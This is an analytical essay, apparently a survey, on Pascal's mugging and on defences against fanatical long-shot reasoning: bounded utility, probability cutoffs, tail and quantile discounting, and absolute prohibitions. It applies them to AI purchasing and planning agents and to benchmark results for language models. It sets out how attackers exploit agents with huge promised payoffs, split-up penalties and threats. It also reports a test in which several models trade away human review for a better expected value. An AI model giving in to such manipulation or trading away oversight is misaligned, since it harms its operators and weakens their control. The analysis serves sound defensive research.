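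This does affect the dominance rule. X dominates Y if the galaxy is empty, but neither dominates if the galaxy contains the lives in the table. A tie-break that favours the likelier payoff would then choose Y, giving up a 49.5 percent chance of creating 9 million lives for a 0.5 percent chance of creating 1 million. If the agent also has a wide independent background, the rule still requires X until the payoffs are several times ρ.

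Wilkinson moves the remote events to ancient Egypt and distinguishes two kinds of dependence on them. In the more serious kind, the agent's ranking of options depends on what actually happened. An agent with a bounded utility function has this problem, because the better the Egyptians' lives were, the closer the world's value is to the limit and the less any further gain counts. To avoid it, a theory must satisfy Background Independence, meaning that adding the same known amount of value to every outcome never changes the ranking. The dominance rule satisfies this because the addition shifts both options equally.

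The milder kind of dependence is on the agent's uncertainty about Egypt, which can make a long shot compulsory, just as the magic box made Methuselah's gamble compulsory. If that uncertainty follows a Cauchy distribution with a scale of at least v/ε, a probability ε of a large enough payoff stochastically dominates a guaranteed payoff of v. Tarsney relies on this effect to make his rule strict enough, whereas Wilkinson counts it in favour of fanaticism.

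Wilkinson's last argument turns the puzzle about Methuselah looking inside his box into an objection. Suppose the gamble dominates only because the agent is uncertain about life in the ancient Indus Valley Civilisation. Years of excavation could remove that uncertainty, and the gamble would then no longer dominate. Wilkinson finds it "deeply irrational" to hold a view that one knows one would give up after learning more.

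An agent that follows only the dominance rule must gamble before the excavation but may refuse afterwards. It can act consistently by gambling both times, though that means taking the long shot. If it instead refuses whenever the rule allows, it has to gamble while it is ignorant and will refuse once it knows the results, whatever they are. Before the dig, it can foresee that reading the results would lead it to choose what it now ranks as the worse option, so it could be willing to accept a small loss to avoid reading them. It could avoid this problem by committing in advance to a plan, but the plan would have to include the gamble.

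### The same principles turned on fanatics

Russell (2021) shows in *On Two Arguments for Fanaticism* that fanatics must also break the principles that their opponents break, which weakens these arguments.

The galaxy argument rests on Separability, the principle that adding the same remote prospect to two options never changes which is better. Wilkinson's *Egyptology and Fanaticism*, a 2023 reply to Russell, gives a short proof that Separability conflicts with stochastic dominance. The proof starts with two options that depend on the toss of a fair coin. Option H gives a play of the St. Petersburg game if the coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails. Option T does the reverse. Both offer the same payoffs with the same probabilities, so they are equally good.

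Suppose that a distant galaxy will gain exactly what H would yield. Together, H and the galaxy yield twice the prize from the game on heads and nothing on tails, while T and the galaxy yield one prize whichever way the coin lands.

| Total payoff | Chance with H | Chance with T |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/2 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 1/2 |
| 4 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| 8 | 1/8 | 1/8 |

The remaining rows are identical too, so T now dominates H. The galaxy has broken the tie between the two options, and the proof doesn't multiply any payoff by a probability. Anyone who accepts stochastic dominance and cares only about the total must let remote events affect at least some choices.

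The Indus argument depends on a principle that Russell calls Negative Reflection. If one option isn't better than another whatever the answer to some question, it isn't better before the agent learns the answer. Fanatics violate this principle too. Beckstead and Thomas show how a reckless agent can construct a gamble that is better than each of its possible results. They choose a payoff x₁ so large that a 1/2 chance of it is better than some starting payoff, then x₂ so large that a 1/4 chance of it is better than a certain x₁, and so on. A gamble with a 1/2ⁿ chance of each xₙ is at least as good as a 1/2ⁿ chance of any one xₙ alone, which is better than a certain xₙ₋₁. So whatever the gamble pays, the agent would rather have an unplayed copy of it.

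If the second of two independent gambles of this kind is improved slightly, it becomes better than the first by stochastic dominance. But once a fanatical agent learns what the second gamble pays, it prefers the first, whatever the amount. This is as awkward as the Indus case, so Negative Reflection can't be a reason to accept fanaticism, and together with stochastic dominance it rules fanaticism out.

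Weaker versions of both principles still support fanaticism. Russell proves that fanaticism follows from stochastic dominance if Separability holds for options with finitely many outcomes and a large enough gain far away can always make up for a loss nearby. This would rescue the galaxy argument, but its defenders would have to explain why remote events should be irrelevant to finite gambles when they are relevant to infinite ones. Wilkinson replies that the argument's premises can be defended, whereas Russell leaves the question open.

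The replacement for Negative Reflection is a version of the Sure Thing Principle. If two options are equally good supposing some event doesn't happen, the comparison between them should depend only on what they offer if it does. Russell combines this with stochastic dominance, Background Independence and the assumption that remote gains and losses can offset nearby ones. He also assumes Simple Comparability, on which a fair coin toss between a good outcome and a bad one must be good, bad or neutral. An agent who satisfies all of these principles is fanatical about gains or about losses.

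The dominance rule avoids the inconsistency by rejecting Simple Comparability, since without background uncertainty it leaves many such coin tosses unranked against doing nothing. Russell counts this among the consistent positions but calls its rejection of fanaticism "half-hearted", because it doesn't rank refusing higher either.

An agent whose tie-break always refuses cannot use that escape if its refusals count as preferences. It then ranks every coin toss between a gain and a loss below doing nothing, which satisfies Simple Comparability, so it must violate one of the other principles or be fanatical in one direction. An agent with the worst-case tie-break is fanatical about losses. It gives in to threats because it would rather lose any amount for certain than run the smallest risk of losing more.

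Russell ends undecided, and the exchange leaves the two sides more evenly matched. The dominance rule is odd in depending on remote events, but any theory that respects dominance and lets enough value in one place replace value in another has some form of this dependence. The oddity is therefore a poor reason to pay the mugger.

### Cancelling the insurance

In *Against Anti-Fanaticism*, Tarsney (2023) uses much weaker premises to argue against reliably refusing long shots, without recommending fanaticism. He first points out that real long shots seldom involve choosing between certainty and a tiny chance. For example, a voter's candidate usually already has a fair chance of winning, and one vote raises that chance very slightly. Someone who dislikes long shots should object to giving up a sure benefit for such a small increase, whatever the starting probability.

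Tarsney calls the general form of this attitude anti-fanaticism. For some fixed improvement and some small probability, an anti-fanatical agent always prefers the sure improvement to moving that much probability, or less, from a worse outcome to a better one, no matter how far apart the two outcomes are.

An insurance example shows the problem. Exactly one of four equally likely accidents will happen, and it will cost the agent 5 units. The agent has 9 units and four policies, each of which costs 1 unit and covers a different accident. If it always prefers saving 1 unit for certain to reducing its chance of an uninsured accident by 25 percentage points, it will cancel the policies one by one.

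| Policies cancelled | If accident 1 happens | Accident 2 | Accident 3 | Accident 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 1 | 1 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 7 | 7 |
| 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 8 |
| 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

Each cancellation saves the agent 1 unit for certain and exposes it to one more accident. The agent's own standard ranks every row above the previous one, yet it starts with 5 units and ends with 4 for certain. A 25 percent shift in probability isn't small, but the argument also works with a million accidents and a million policies, where each shift is much smaller. If each accident cost 1,000,001 units, the agent would save a million in premiums and be certain to lose slightly more than that.

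The general proof needs three principles:

- Acyclicity says that if an agent prefers each option in a series to the one before, it must not prefer the first to the last.
- Minimal Dominance says that it must prefer the better of two certain outcomes.
- The third says that any outcome could be at least a little better. The matching argument about losses needs any outcome to be capable of being worse.

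None of these premises requires value to be unlimited, since the improvements could become smaller and smaller. Tarsney thinks Acyclicity is the only one an opponent could plausibly deny. He admits that a very long cycle is less embarrassing than a short one. An agent that ignores only probability differences below 10⁻¹⁵ need not have a cycle shorter than 10¹⁵ steps, so the agent would be hard to exploit with a money pump.

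The proof doesn't show that the agent should take long shots. To get a positive conclusion from the same example, Tarsney has to assume that the agent ranks every pair of options and has transitive preferences, and he is inclined to reject the first assumption. Even with both assumptions, it follows only that for any fixed improvement and any small probability, the agent will sometimes prefer a probability shift of that size or smaller to the improvement. An agent with a bounded utility function can satisfy that condition and still refuse the mugger.

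He concludes that people who find fanaticism counterintuitive should favour incomplete preferences that are neither fanatical nor anti-fanatical. An agent with such preferences starts out preferring full insurance to none and has no other preferences among the rows. Each time it chooses, it adopts a preference for what it chose. After three cancellations, it regards its position as at least as good as full insurance, which it prefers to no insurance, so it keeps the last policy. It acts like an agent that always refuses long shots until doing so would contradict its own preferences.

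This argument gives no reason to reject the dominance rule. Without a background, the rule leaves each cancellation unranked but ranks full insurance above none. An agent that applied the rule afresh at each step could still cancel all four policies, so it needs the same memory or planning that protects it from money pumps. With a Laplace background of 21 units or more, the rule requires every policy by Tarsney's Sufficiency Theorem, since each covers an expected loss of 1.25 and costs 1.

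The argument is really against an agent whose tie-break is always to refuse. If it refuses to pay for protection every time the rule allows, it can end up certainly worse off by its own measure. A mugger would struggle to exploit this. Refusing a trillion strangers, each with a one-in-a-trillion chance of being honest, is a sure loss only if one of them is bound to be honest, and someone who makes empty promises can't arrange that. The loss is more likely to come from skipping ordinary precautions. An agent that skips every easy safety check because each one prevents only a one-in-a-million failure will eventually skip one that would have prevented an actual failure.

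## Other defences put to the same test

Designers who want to stop the mugger without giving up expected value can change what goes into the calculation. They can limit how much any outcome is worth, leave out very small probabilities, or rule out certain acts before the calculation starts.

One offer is enough to compare these defences. A stranger demands 1 unit and can promise any amount in return, and the agent's credence that he will keep his promise is one in a trillion. An expected-value maximiser pays once the promise exceeds a trillion units. An agent that follows the stochastic dominance rule, with a Laplace background whose scale is a billion, is required to pay only up to a thousandth of a unit, so it may pay or refuse.

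### A limit on value

An agent that values no outcome above M will meet demands up to about p × M, or a billionth of a unit if M is 1,000. Unlike the dominance rule, a bounded utility function forbids paying more than this limit. But *Expected Choiceworthiness and Fanaticism* (Baker, 2024) points out that the bound has to be low enough. If M were 10 trillion, the agent would hand over the unit.

Lowering M doesn't shrink the ceiling indefinitely if the agent also counts its background uncertainty. Suppose utility levels off exponentially towards M for gains and −M for losses, and the background is a Laplace distribution centred on zero with scale ρ. The chance of an enormous reward is still worth p × M on average. But the unit that the agent gives up is now worth less, because the background often carries the total to a part of the scale where one unit hardly matters. Its average worth is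 M/(M + ρ). Dividing one by the other gives a ceiling of about

p × (M + ρ).

This is a calculation for small p, not a published result. It shows that a low bound can lower the ceiling to p × ρ, the ceiling under stochastic dominance, but no further. An agent that maximises expected utility never chooses a dominated option if its utility always rises with payoff, so it must make every payment that dominance requires.

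The protection also depends on where the agent starts. With the same function, M at 1,000 and no background uncertainty, an agent at zero refuses the test offer, but one that is 21,000 units below zero accepts it. For that agent, losing another unit lowers utility by less than a billionth of a unit, while a one-in-a-trillion chance of rising to the top of the scale is worth two billionths. An agent that is 21,000 units above zero turns down the promise but gives in to an equally improbable threat, because handing over a unit barely lowers its utility, while the threatened loss would take it from near the top of the scale to the bottom.

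Tarsney finds the same pattern in a more realistic choice. An agent with bounded utility who expects humanity to survive and flourish will tend to prefer a tiny reduction in the risk of extinction to saving a life for certain, because saving the life would probably add little utility to a world already close to the upper bound. Beckstead and Thomas imagine a utopia whose historians can't quite rule out that the past was secretly horrible. An agent with bounded utility there may prefer an option that helps a few people only if the past was horrible to one that helps everyone only if it wasn't.

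Near either limit, the agent also becomes almost indifferent to enormous differences. In another of Beckstead and Thomas's examples, a coin toss gives 10¹⁰ years of happy life on heads and an hour of misery on tails. A second toss gives 10⁸⁰ years of happy life on heads and an hour and one second of misery on tails. If 10¹⁰ years is close enough to the upper limit, the agent chooses the first toss to avoid the extra second. Kosonen (2022), in *Tiny Probabilities of Vast Value*, gives a similar example at the lower limit, where an even chance of one more lollipop can outweigh an even chance of vastly more unhappy lives. She also shows that an agent that values total welfare but has bounded utility will sometimes choose a prospect that is worse for some people and better for nobody.

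Razdan objects that the bound is arbitrary, since a machine built to make paperclips might value each one as much as the last without being obviously irrational. This objection is stronger against bounded utility as a standard of rationality than as a design choice. A company that builds a purchasing agent decides what the agent values, and it can reasonably decide that no saving is worth more than the annual budget. Razdan recommends a bound wherever the goal has a natural saturation point. He also warns that a reward might raise the bound, for instance by giving the agent a longer life or more computing power. That could happen if the bound applied to each year separately, but not if it applied to the agent's total utility.

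Uncertainty about values is a harder problem. Baker discusses agents that are unsure which moral theory is right and weigh each theory's verdict by their credence in the theory and by how much is at stake according to it. If such an agent gives 1 percent credence to a theory on which value has no limit, the mugger only has to promise about a hundred times as much. The same would apply to a machine that is unsure what its designers wanted and weighs the candidate goals in this way.

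### Ignoring small probabilities

Nicolaus Bernoulli, who devised the St. Petersburg game, proposed in 1714 that very improbable cases should be ignored. Bradley Monton revives the idea in *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility* and calls it Nicolausian discounting. The agent sets very small probabilities to zero, whatever is at stake, and then maximises expected utility. Rethink Priorities' *An epistemic defense of rounding down* also argues that there are sometimes good reasons to do this.

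Whether the defence stops the test offer depends on the cutoff. Kosonen reports that the eighteenth-century naturalist Buffon chose 1 in 10,000, the chance that a man of 56 would die within a day, a risk sensible people disregard. Condorcet chose 1 in 144,768 for a similar reason. Either cutoff blocks the offer. Monton suggests 1 in 2 quadrillion, though he thinks people may reasonably differ. That cutoff would have protected Bostrom's Pascal, whose credence was 1 in 10 quadrillion, but it doesn't block the test offer, which is 2,000 times likelier than the cutoff.

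Once an offer's probability exceeds the cutoff, nothing limits the demand. An attacker who raises the agent's credence from just below the cutoff to just above it can ask for everything the agent has, whereas under dominance or bounded utility the same increase would barely raise the most he could demand. He could also combine promises to exceed the cutoff. If it is one in 10 billion, he could offer 200 independent promises, each with a one-in-a-trillion chance of being kept, and the chance that at least one is kept would be above it. Beckstead and Thomas add that an agent with a cutoff must rank creating one life at a probability just above it at least as high as creating 10⁸⁰ lives at a probability just below. They suggest that a vague cutoff might help, but a program needs a definite procedure, and an attacker who can make repeated offers can look for the point at which it starts paying.

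Barrington (2022), in *Deontological decision theory*, objects that below the cutoff, the agent no longer distinguishes a small risk from a much smaller one, or a bad outcome from a far worse one. It would accept a one-in-a-trillion risk of killing everybody for a penny. Razdan replies that most catastrophic risks are far above any realistic cutoff, and that specialists can assess the rest separately. But risks can also add up across agents. In Kosonen's example, many defence systems could probably stop an asteroid between them, but nobody fires if every operator ignores their own system's tiny chance of hitting it.

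### Dividing one event into many

A probability cutoff on outcomes also depends on how finely the agent describes them. Pruss (2022), in *How to discount small probabilities*, considers a game that pays a whole number of dollars, drawn at random from −1 up to some huge number. The game is obviously worth playing, but every outcome is less likely than the cutoff, so the agent would have to ignore them all. Background uncertainty makes this worse, because if the background value has a continuous distribution, each exact total has a probability of zero.

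Nicholas Smith's version, which he calls rationally negligible probabilities, handles Pruss's game. According to Razdan, Smith lets the cutoff vary with the context but never lets it exceed the probability of the most likely outcome. All outcomes in the game are equally likely, so none falls below the cutoff. Kosonen notes that Smith's principle permits agents to ignore small probabilities but doesn't require them to, so, like the dominance rule, it leaves an agent free to pay.

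An attacker can still exploit how an agent divides up the possibilities. Suppose a supplier offers a purchasing agent a contract that saves it 1 unit but carries an even chance of a penalty, set by a random draw at one of a trillion different amounts between 100 and 200. Each amount has a probability of half a trillionth, so an agent that ignores outcomes with probabilities below one in 10 billion can ignore all the penalties and sign. Smith's condition doesn't prevent this, because the most likely outcome, no penalty, has a probability of one half. A cap on the total probability that the agent may ignore would prevent it. Tarsney mentions versions with such a cap, but thinks they remain too sensitive to how the agent divides up the possibilities.

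The same trick can make the agent choose a dominated option. Suppose option Q has an even chance of paying 10 or 11, while option O has an even chance of paying 10 or one of a trillion amounts between 12 and 13. O stochastically dominates Q. But the agent ignores each of O's larger prizes, values O at 10 and Q at 10.5, and chooses Q. Tarsney names Isaacs among the philosophers who have objected to cutoffs on such grounds. Using the ignored outcomes to break ties, a common reply, doesn't help here because the agent values Q above O.

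The agent could instead discard dominated options before it ignores anything. That solves the problem for this pair, but Beckstead and Thomas point out that dominance reasoning doesn't help when one option almost dominates another. If O's smaller payoff were 9.99 instead of 10, O would no longer dominate Q. O would still be much better, but the agent would still choose Q.

Cutoffs also expose the agent to money pumps. Kosonen describes two lottery tickets, one that pays a modest prize for at least five correct numbers and one that pays a great prize for all seven. She uses them against a related rule, on which agents ignore whatever they know won't happen, but the example works against cutoffs too. Suppose the agent holds the five-number ticket and the chance of matching all seven is below its cutoff. It wants to keep its ticket, but it knows that if the first five numbers match, the chance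 of matching the last two will be above the cutoff and it will swap. It will therefore pay a fee now to prevent the later offer, although it could keep its ticket for free by declining the swap.

Cibinel's *A dilemma for Nicolausian discounting* (2023) generalises the division problem. In some lotteries every outcome is improbable, yet an agent plainly shouldn't ignore them, so it needs a procedure for deciding when small probabilities count. Cibinel argues that such a procedure leads either to fanatical verdicts or to cyclic preferences, like those of the agent that cancelled its insurance policies one by one. A defender can accept one of these results and try to show that it does little harm.

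### A cutoff based on malfunction

Razdan tries to make the cutoff less arbitrary by tying it to the agent's reliability. Any machine has some chance of being badly mistaken about its situation because of a hardware fault, corrupted software or deception. Razdan gives 10⁻¹⁰ or less as an example of this chance. He argues that the agent should ignore any claim less likely than that, because a malfunction would always better explain any apparent evidence for it. With a cutoff of 10⁻¹⁰, the agent ignores the test offer.

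The argument proves less than Razdan thinks. Any particular sequence of 40 coin tosses has a probability of about one in a trillion, yet an agent that watches 40 tosses should believe what it sees. A malfunction could just as easily have shown it any other sequence, so seeing this one is no sign of a malfunction. Evidence can therefore establish a claim whose initial probability was below the cutoff. The argument works better against a mugger, because a liar would say exactly what an honest stranger with magic powers would say.

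A cutoff set this way also makes reliable agents easier to exploit. If engineers reduce the chance of malfunction to 10⁻¹³ and lower the cutoff to match, the cutoff no longer excludes the test offer. Razdan suggests that several independent agents could vote, which would let them take smaller probabilities seriously. With three agents that each fail with probability 10⁻¹⁰, the chance that two or more fail is about 3 × 10⁻²⁰, so the committee would pay a mugger that each member would ignore on its own.

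Razdan treats the chance of malfunction as the minimum cutoff, so designers may set a higher one, but they would then need another reason for the number they chose. Counting deception as a malfunction could provide that reason, but it might raise the cutoff too far. If one message in a hundred is fraudulent, an agent that ignored every outcome with a probability below 1% would overlook many ordinary risks.

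### Trimming the extremes

Tail discounting avoids the division problem by ignoring extreme outcomes instead of improbable ones. The agent orders a prospect's outcomes from worst to best, sets aside a fixed share of probability at each end, and takes the expected value of the rest. Wilkinson's repair for undefined expected values also cuts both ends, but it shrinks the cuts towards zero. Beckstead and Thomas use the discarded ends to break ties, which keeps the rule consistent with stochastic dominance.

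Suppose the agent trims one part in 10 billion from each end of the distribution. In the test offer, the reward falls entirely within the trimmed part, so the agent counts only the loss of 1 unit and refuses. It plays Pruss's game, because trimming removes only a tiny share of the possible prizes. It also rejects the supplier's contract, because dividing the penalty into a trillion amounts still leaves an even chance of a large loss, far more than trimming removes.

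Background uncertainty weakens the protection slightly. When a reward takes up part of the discarded top end, the agent counts some good background results that it would otherwise discard. With a Laplace background, this effect is worth about 22 × p × ρ to an agent that trims one part in 10 billion. If ρ is a billion, the agent will pay up to 0.022 units, compared with the 0.001 that dominance requires, but it still refuses to pay 1.

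Trimming the tails leaves a larger gap in the middle of the distribution. Tarsney points out that if the chance of human extinction is one half, an agent that trims the tails values a slight reduction in it as much as an expected-value maximiser does. Suppose the agent already thinks there is an even chance of a disaster that would destroy 10 trillion units of value. A stranger offers to make it less likely in return for 1 unit, and the agent thinks paying would lower the chance by one in a trillion. Paying is then worth about 10 units, and trimming doesn't change that. However, the attacker can't make the stakes as large as he likes, because the attack only works with a disaster the agent already thinks is fairly likely.

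Tarsney also constructs a stricter rule, quantile discounting, under which an agent can refuse this offer too. A quantile is a position in the ordering from worst to best, such as the median or the 99th percentile. The rule compares two prospects position by position. The agent prefers one prospect if it is better over a large enough range of positions and the other is better over at most a tiny share of them, no matter how much better the other is there. Without background uncertainty, paying this stranger is better over only one in a trillion of the positions, so an agent whose threshold is one in 10 billion refuses.

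Background uncertainty weakens quantile discounting far more than tail discounting. In the test offer, the tiny chance of an enormous reward improves the highest positions most, because results there are furthest apart. With a Laplace background whose scale is a billion, paying is better over about the top thousandth of positions. This figure is a calculation, not a published result. An agent whose threshold is one in 10 billion therefore can't dismiss the offer. Tarsney leaves open what the agent should do then. If it falls back on expected value, it pays, and would pay up to about 10 million units. To refuse the test offer, it needs a threshold of at least about one in a thousand.

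The two rules correspond to the two sides of Cibinel's dilemma. Tail discounting gives fanatical verdicts about probabilities in the middle, while quantile discounting leads to cycles. With a threshold of one in 10 billion, the shortest cycle would take about 10 billion steps. No person would live long enough to complete that many trades, but a program making a thousand trades a second could do it in about four months.

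### Acts the agent will not perform

The remaining defence forbids certain acts without changing the agent's values or probabilities. *Absolutist AI* (Barrington, 2023) proposes training AI systems with constraints that no amount of value can override. Barrington argues that if a system concludes that killing millions of people would be best, it is much more likely that its goals are wrong than that its designers want the killing. A persuasive case for a prohibited act is therefore evidence that something has gone wrong. Designers could require the part of the system that pursues value to get approval for its acts from a separate module, which would veto prohibited ones.

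In Barrington's model, the agent first compares how seriously each option is expected to violate its duties, and uses expected value only to break ties. If the stranger demands an act that is certain to kill someone, the agent refuses whatever he promises. If he demands 1 unit of money, paying violates no duty, so the options tie and the agent pays. Designers could cap its losses by forbidding it to spend more than a fixed budget, but it would still pay muggers within that budget.

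Prohibitions also need a way to handle risk, because almost everything an agent does has some chance of killing someone. Barrington proposes rounding the expected violation. If the agent rounds to the nearest tenth of a killing, an act with a 4 percent chance of killing one person counts as no violation, and the agent decides by expected value. That lets the agent drive to a shop, but it also lets a mugger who can promise unlimited value persuade it to do anything whose risk rounds to zero. An attacker might split an act that is certain to kill into many small risks and request them one at a time. Barrington suggests rounding more finely as risks accumulate, which works only if the agent keeps track of what it has already done.

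A mugger can even exploit the constraint itself. This is an inference from Barrington's model, and he does not discuss it. Suppose the seriousness of a violation grows in proportion to the number of killings, without limit. The stranger says that unless the agent kills one person today, he will take control of it and make it kill 10¹⁴ people. If those killings would count as the agent's own violations, and the agent gives the threat a one-in-a-trillion chance of being true, then refusing leads to 100 expected killings, so the agent kills one person. Designers can prevent this by applying the constraint to each act separately, instead of having the agent minimise its expected violations over time.

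The table compares the defences. In the first column of results, ρ is a billion.

| Defence | Response to the test offer | What an attacker can still obtain | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (expected value) | Pays | Any demand, if he promises enough | Unlimited losses |
| Stochastic dominance rule | May refuse or pay | About p × ρ by right; more if the tie-break rule allows | Leaves many choices undecided |
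| Bounded utility | Refuses unless M is close to a trillion or more | About p × (M + ρ); more if the agent is far from the middle of its scale | Near-indifference to very large differences |
| Fixed cutoff | Refuses if the cutoff is above one in a trillion | Any demand at a credence above the cutoff | Can choose dominated options |
| Cutoff set by malfunction | Refuses if the chance of malfunction is above one in a trillion | Any demand at a credence above the cutoff | Greater reliability weakens the defence |
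| Tail discounting | Refuses if it trims more than one in a trillion | Payments for small changes to risks that are already substantial | Money pumps |
| Quantile discounting | Refuses if its threshold is at least about one in a thousand | About p × ρ divided by the threshold, if expected value decides the remaining choices; more through long series of trades | Cyclic preferences |
| Absolute prohibitions | Pays | Anything not prohibited, including small risks of prohibited acts | Forgoes any benefit that requires a prohibited act |

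## Which AI systems the attack and the remedy apply to

The defences compared so far protect an agent that multiplies its credence in an outcome by the outcome's payoff. Most AI systems were trained to maximise an average, but few do this multiplication when they act. Pascal's mugging threatens a system only if it multiplies in this way, or does something with the same effect, while deciding what to do.

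### Training for expected reward

Reinforcement learning trains a system by trial and error. The system acts, receives a numerical reward, and adjusts itself so that it acts more often in the ways that earned more. Casper gives the usual formula for the value of a situation:

V(sₜ) = E[r(sₜ)] + γ × E[V(sₜ₊₁)]

Here sₜ is the situation at time t, r is the reward, E is the expected value, and γ is a discount factor, usually a little below 1, that makes later rewards count for less. Training therefore optimizes for an expected value, but the finished system may be only a network that turns observations into actions, with no credences or payoffs in it. Some systems store an estimated value for each action and take the action with the highest one. Even then, the estimate is an average of the rewards that followed similar situations in training, and it doesn't include the payoff the stranger promises.

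Suppose a company trains a purchasing agent in a simulated market, where its reward is the money it saves. A stranger's message promising 10 trillion units reaches the agent as an observation, like a price list, and affects the reward only if the simulator later credits the money. If some simulated strangers make such promises and none keeps them, each payment of 5 units to a stranger lowers the reward by 5, and the agent learns to refuse however large the promised sum is.

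If no such strangers appear in training, the agent's response depends on which training examples the message resembles. An agent used to suppliers who honour their rebates might treat the promise as an unusually good rebate and pay. This would be ordinary fraud, which the company could address by adding dishonest strangers to the simulation. That training would help an explicit expected-value maximiser much less, because the attacker could offset the agent's lower credence by promising a larger reward.

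Ordinary training may never expose an agent's weakness to Pascal's mugging. Casper describes an "Achilles heel" as a flaw that causes failures in rare situations but barely affects normal performance, and argues that even a very capable system could still have one.

An attacker who makes threats may choose his targets by how they respond. A system that learns only from the rewards after each decision will learn to pay if paying averts the harm. Casper notes that a system can instead optimise its policy as a whole by learning from the total reward for an episode, including rewards from before the decision. Such a system could in principle learn to refuse if refusers attract fewer threats, but this requires attackers to be able to tell who refuses. In a story by Miller and colleagues, a machine gives itself an enormous penalty for ever giving in to blackmail, and takes care to convince potential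 blackmailers that it has done so.

### Limits on reward

Designers often limit rewards because very large ones can make training unstable. *Human-level control through deep reinforcement learning* (Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues, 2015) describes a system trained to play Atari games with the reward for each change in score limited to between −1 and 1. The system used a discount factor of 0.99, at which a reward of 1 on every step forever adds up to 100. A one-in-a-trillion chance of the best possible future is then worth at most 10⁻¹⁰, far too little to justify giving up a reward of 1.

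However, clipping also shrinks losses. A payment of 5 million in a single step counts as −1, the same as a payment of 1. If a stranger promised a reward on every later step, the agent would need only just over 1 percent credence in the promise for the larger payment to be worthwhile. Clipping also limits only the rewards used in training, so it doesn't protect the finished network if an operator connects it to a planner that scores outcomes in dollars.

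### Where a promise can enter

A planner is more exposed to the attack than a simple trained network. It uses a model of the world to predict the result of each action, and picks the action with the best one. If the model takes in what strangers write, one predicted result of paying may be an enormous reward. Whether that reward affects the decision largely depends on how the planner searches. If it simulates 1,000 random futures before each decision, it has about a one-in-a-billion chance of including a future with a probability of one in a trillion. But a planner that lists its hypotheses, multiplies the reward under each by its probability and adds up the results will include the mugger's hypothesis every time.

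Designers can also simply tell an agent to maximise expected value. Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025), in *Magentic Marketplace*, built a simulated market at Microsoft in which language-model agents buy meals and building work for customers. They told each buying agent to maximise its customer's utility, which they defined as

utility = value × fit − price.

Fit is 1 if the order includes everything the customer asked for and 0 otherwise, and value is twice the average price of the items. An agent that followed this formula exactly would be immune to the mugging, because nothing a seller promises beyond the order can raise the utility. An agent instructed to make as much money as possible would not have this protection.

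Language-model agents are the hardest to classify because they reason about stakes in words, and a credence exists as a number only if the model writes one down. This makes some of the proposed defences awkward to implement. Razdan recommends screening out any promise with a probability below the cutoff before it reaches the agent's decision module, and having the agent keep an estimate of how common malicious offers are, updated from experience. In a language-model agent, the designers would first have to make the model state a probability, and then rely on the model to use that probability in its decision.

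There is some evidence that language models act on the probabilities they state. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025) examined models that could accept or decline contracts for tasks they might fail. Their decisions approximately matched those of an expected-utility maximiser that believed the model's stated chance of success. This doesn't establish that models treat a stranger's promise the same way, but it makes it plausible that some use a probability p that an attacker could try to offset by promising a larger payoff.

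### Language models and ordinary lotteries

The models best at mathematics choose most like expected-value maximisers. In *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026) presented 20 language models with three pairs of gambles in many forms, and compared their choices with those of 360 people and of an imaginary agent that always maximises expected payoff. Among the leading commercial models, those built for step-by-step reasoning had correlations of 0.86 to 1 with this agent, while conversational models had correlations below 0.5. The correlation for the human participants was only 0.14, probably because the researchers had picked gambles on which people tend to depart from expected value. Comparisons between versions of the same open models suggest that training in mathematical reasoning is the main cause of the difference between models.

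In some trials, Ge and colleagues replaced the stated odds with a list of 20 or 100 past results. All the leading models moved away from expected value, and the conversational models moved much further than the rest. A mugging describes the gamble in words and numbers, and reasoning models stay closest to expected value when a gamble is presented that way.

*The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (2026) measured how often models chose a gamble over a sure amount. GPT-5-nano chose the gamble 99.9 percent of the time when the gamble had the higher expected value and 0.2 percent of the time when it had the lower. For the older GPT-4o-mini, the figures were 83 and 54 percent.

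Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026) found the same change across generations in *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors*, a study for Rethink Priorities. They offered models a 50 percent chance of 20 tokens or a sure amount between 5 and 15, repeated each choice 50 times, and recorded the amount at which the model switched to the sure option. GPT-4.1 switched at 7.57 tokens, GPT-5.1 at 9.29 and GPT-5.6 at 9.49. Because the offers rose in steps of one token, GPT-5.6's result counts as perfect risk neutrality. Early models came closer to risk neutrality when they saw all the sure amounts together or wrote out their reasoning first. Mikaelson and colleagues infer that the models calculate the expected value when the format makes that easy, and that newer models do so almost regardless of format.

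Claude Opus 5 was the main exception. In one scenario, an AI system could make 14 of every 100 decisions without human review, or accept a gamble with an equal chance of 80 or 10. Opus 5 calculated that the gamble averaged 45 but still chose the sure 14, on the grounds that oversight catches errors it might not notice. When the sure option was 34, Gemini 3.8 Flash and GPT-5.6 Sol calculated the same average and took the gamble because 45 is more than 34.

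A model that treats expected value as one consideration among several can refuse a mugger even if it accepts the mugger's arithmetic, but its choices are harder to predict. Presenting the sure amounts together instead of separately moved Opus 5's switching point by about 1.5 tokens but did not move those of GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.8 Flash or Grok 4.6.

The models departed from expected value much more consistently when the scenario attached a definite consequence to falling below some level, such as a bridge closing or regulators seizing a bank, and rewording then hardly changed their choices. An operator who wants an agent to refuse large payments reliably might therefore do better to state a hard spending limit and the consequence of breaking it than to ask for general caution.

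### Small chances of large prizes

The tests described so far used moderate odds or moderate prizes, as do many others in the field. *Risk Profiling and Modulation for LLMs* (2025) built two sets of 10,000 lottery questions in which the chance of the larger prize was between 20 and 80 percent. Mikaelson and colleagues tested only even odds and list very small chances of extreme payoffs as future work.

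The St. Petersburg game, which has an infinite expected value, is the closest thing to a mugging in the recent experiments. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Outcome-Level Resemblance and Mechanism-Level Alignment in LLM Risk Decisions*, asked 28 models for the most they would pay to play it. They repeated each question 10 times at the setting that makes answers least random, and 25 models named a finite sum, with a median of $20. They repeated it 30 times at a more random setting, and 26 models named a finite sum, with a median of $10. These are roughly the sums that people offer.

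The models' apparent resistance to long shots disappeared after a small rule change. Huang and colleagues stopped the game after 20 tosses, which makes its expected value exactly $21. At the two settings, 25 and 26 of the 28 models fell into the category for bidding exactly $21 or giving an extreme answer. A player who pays $21 loses money 15 times out of 16. Two dollars of the expected value come from a chance of about one in 524,000 of winning $1,048,576, so a model that bids $21 has counted a very improbable prize at full weight.

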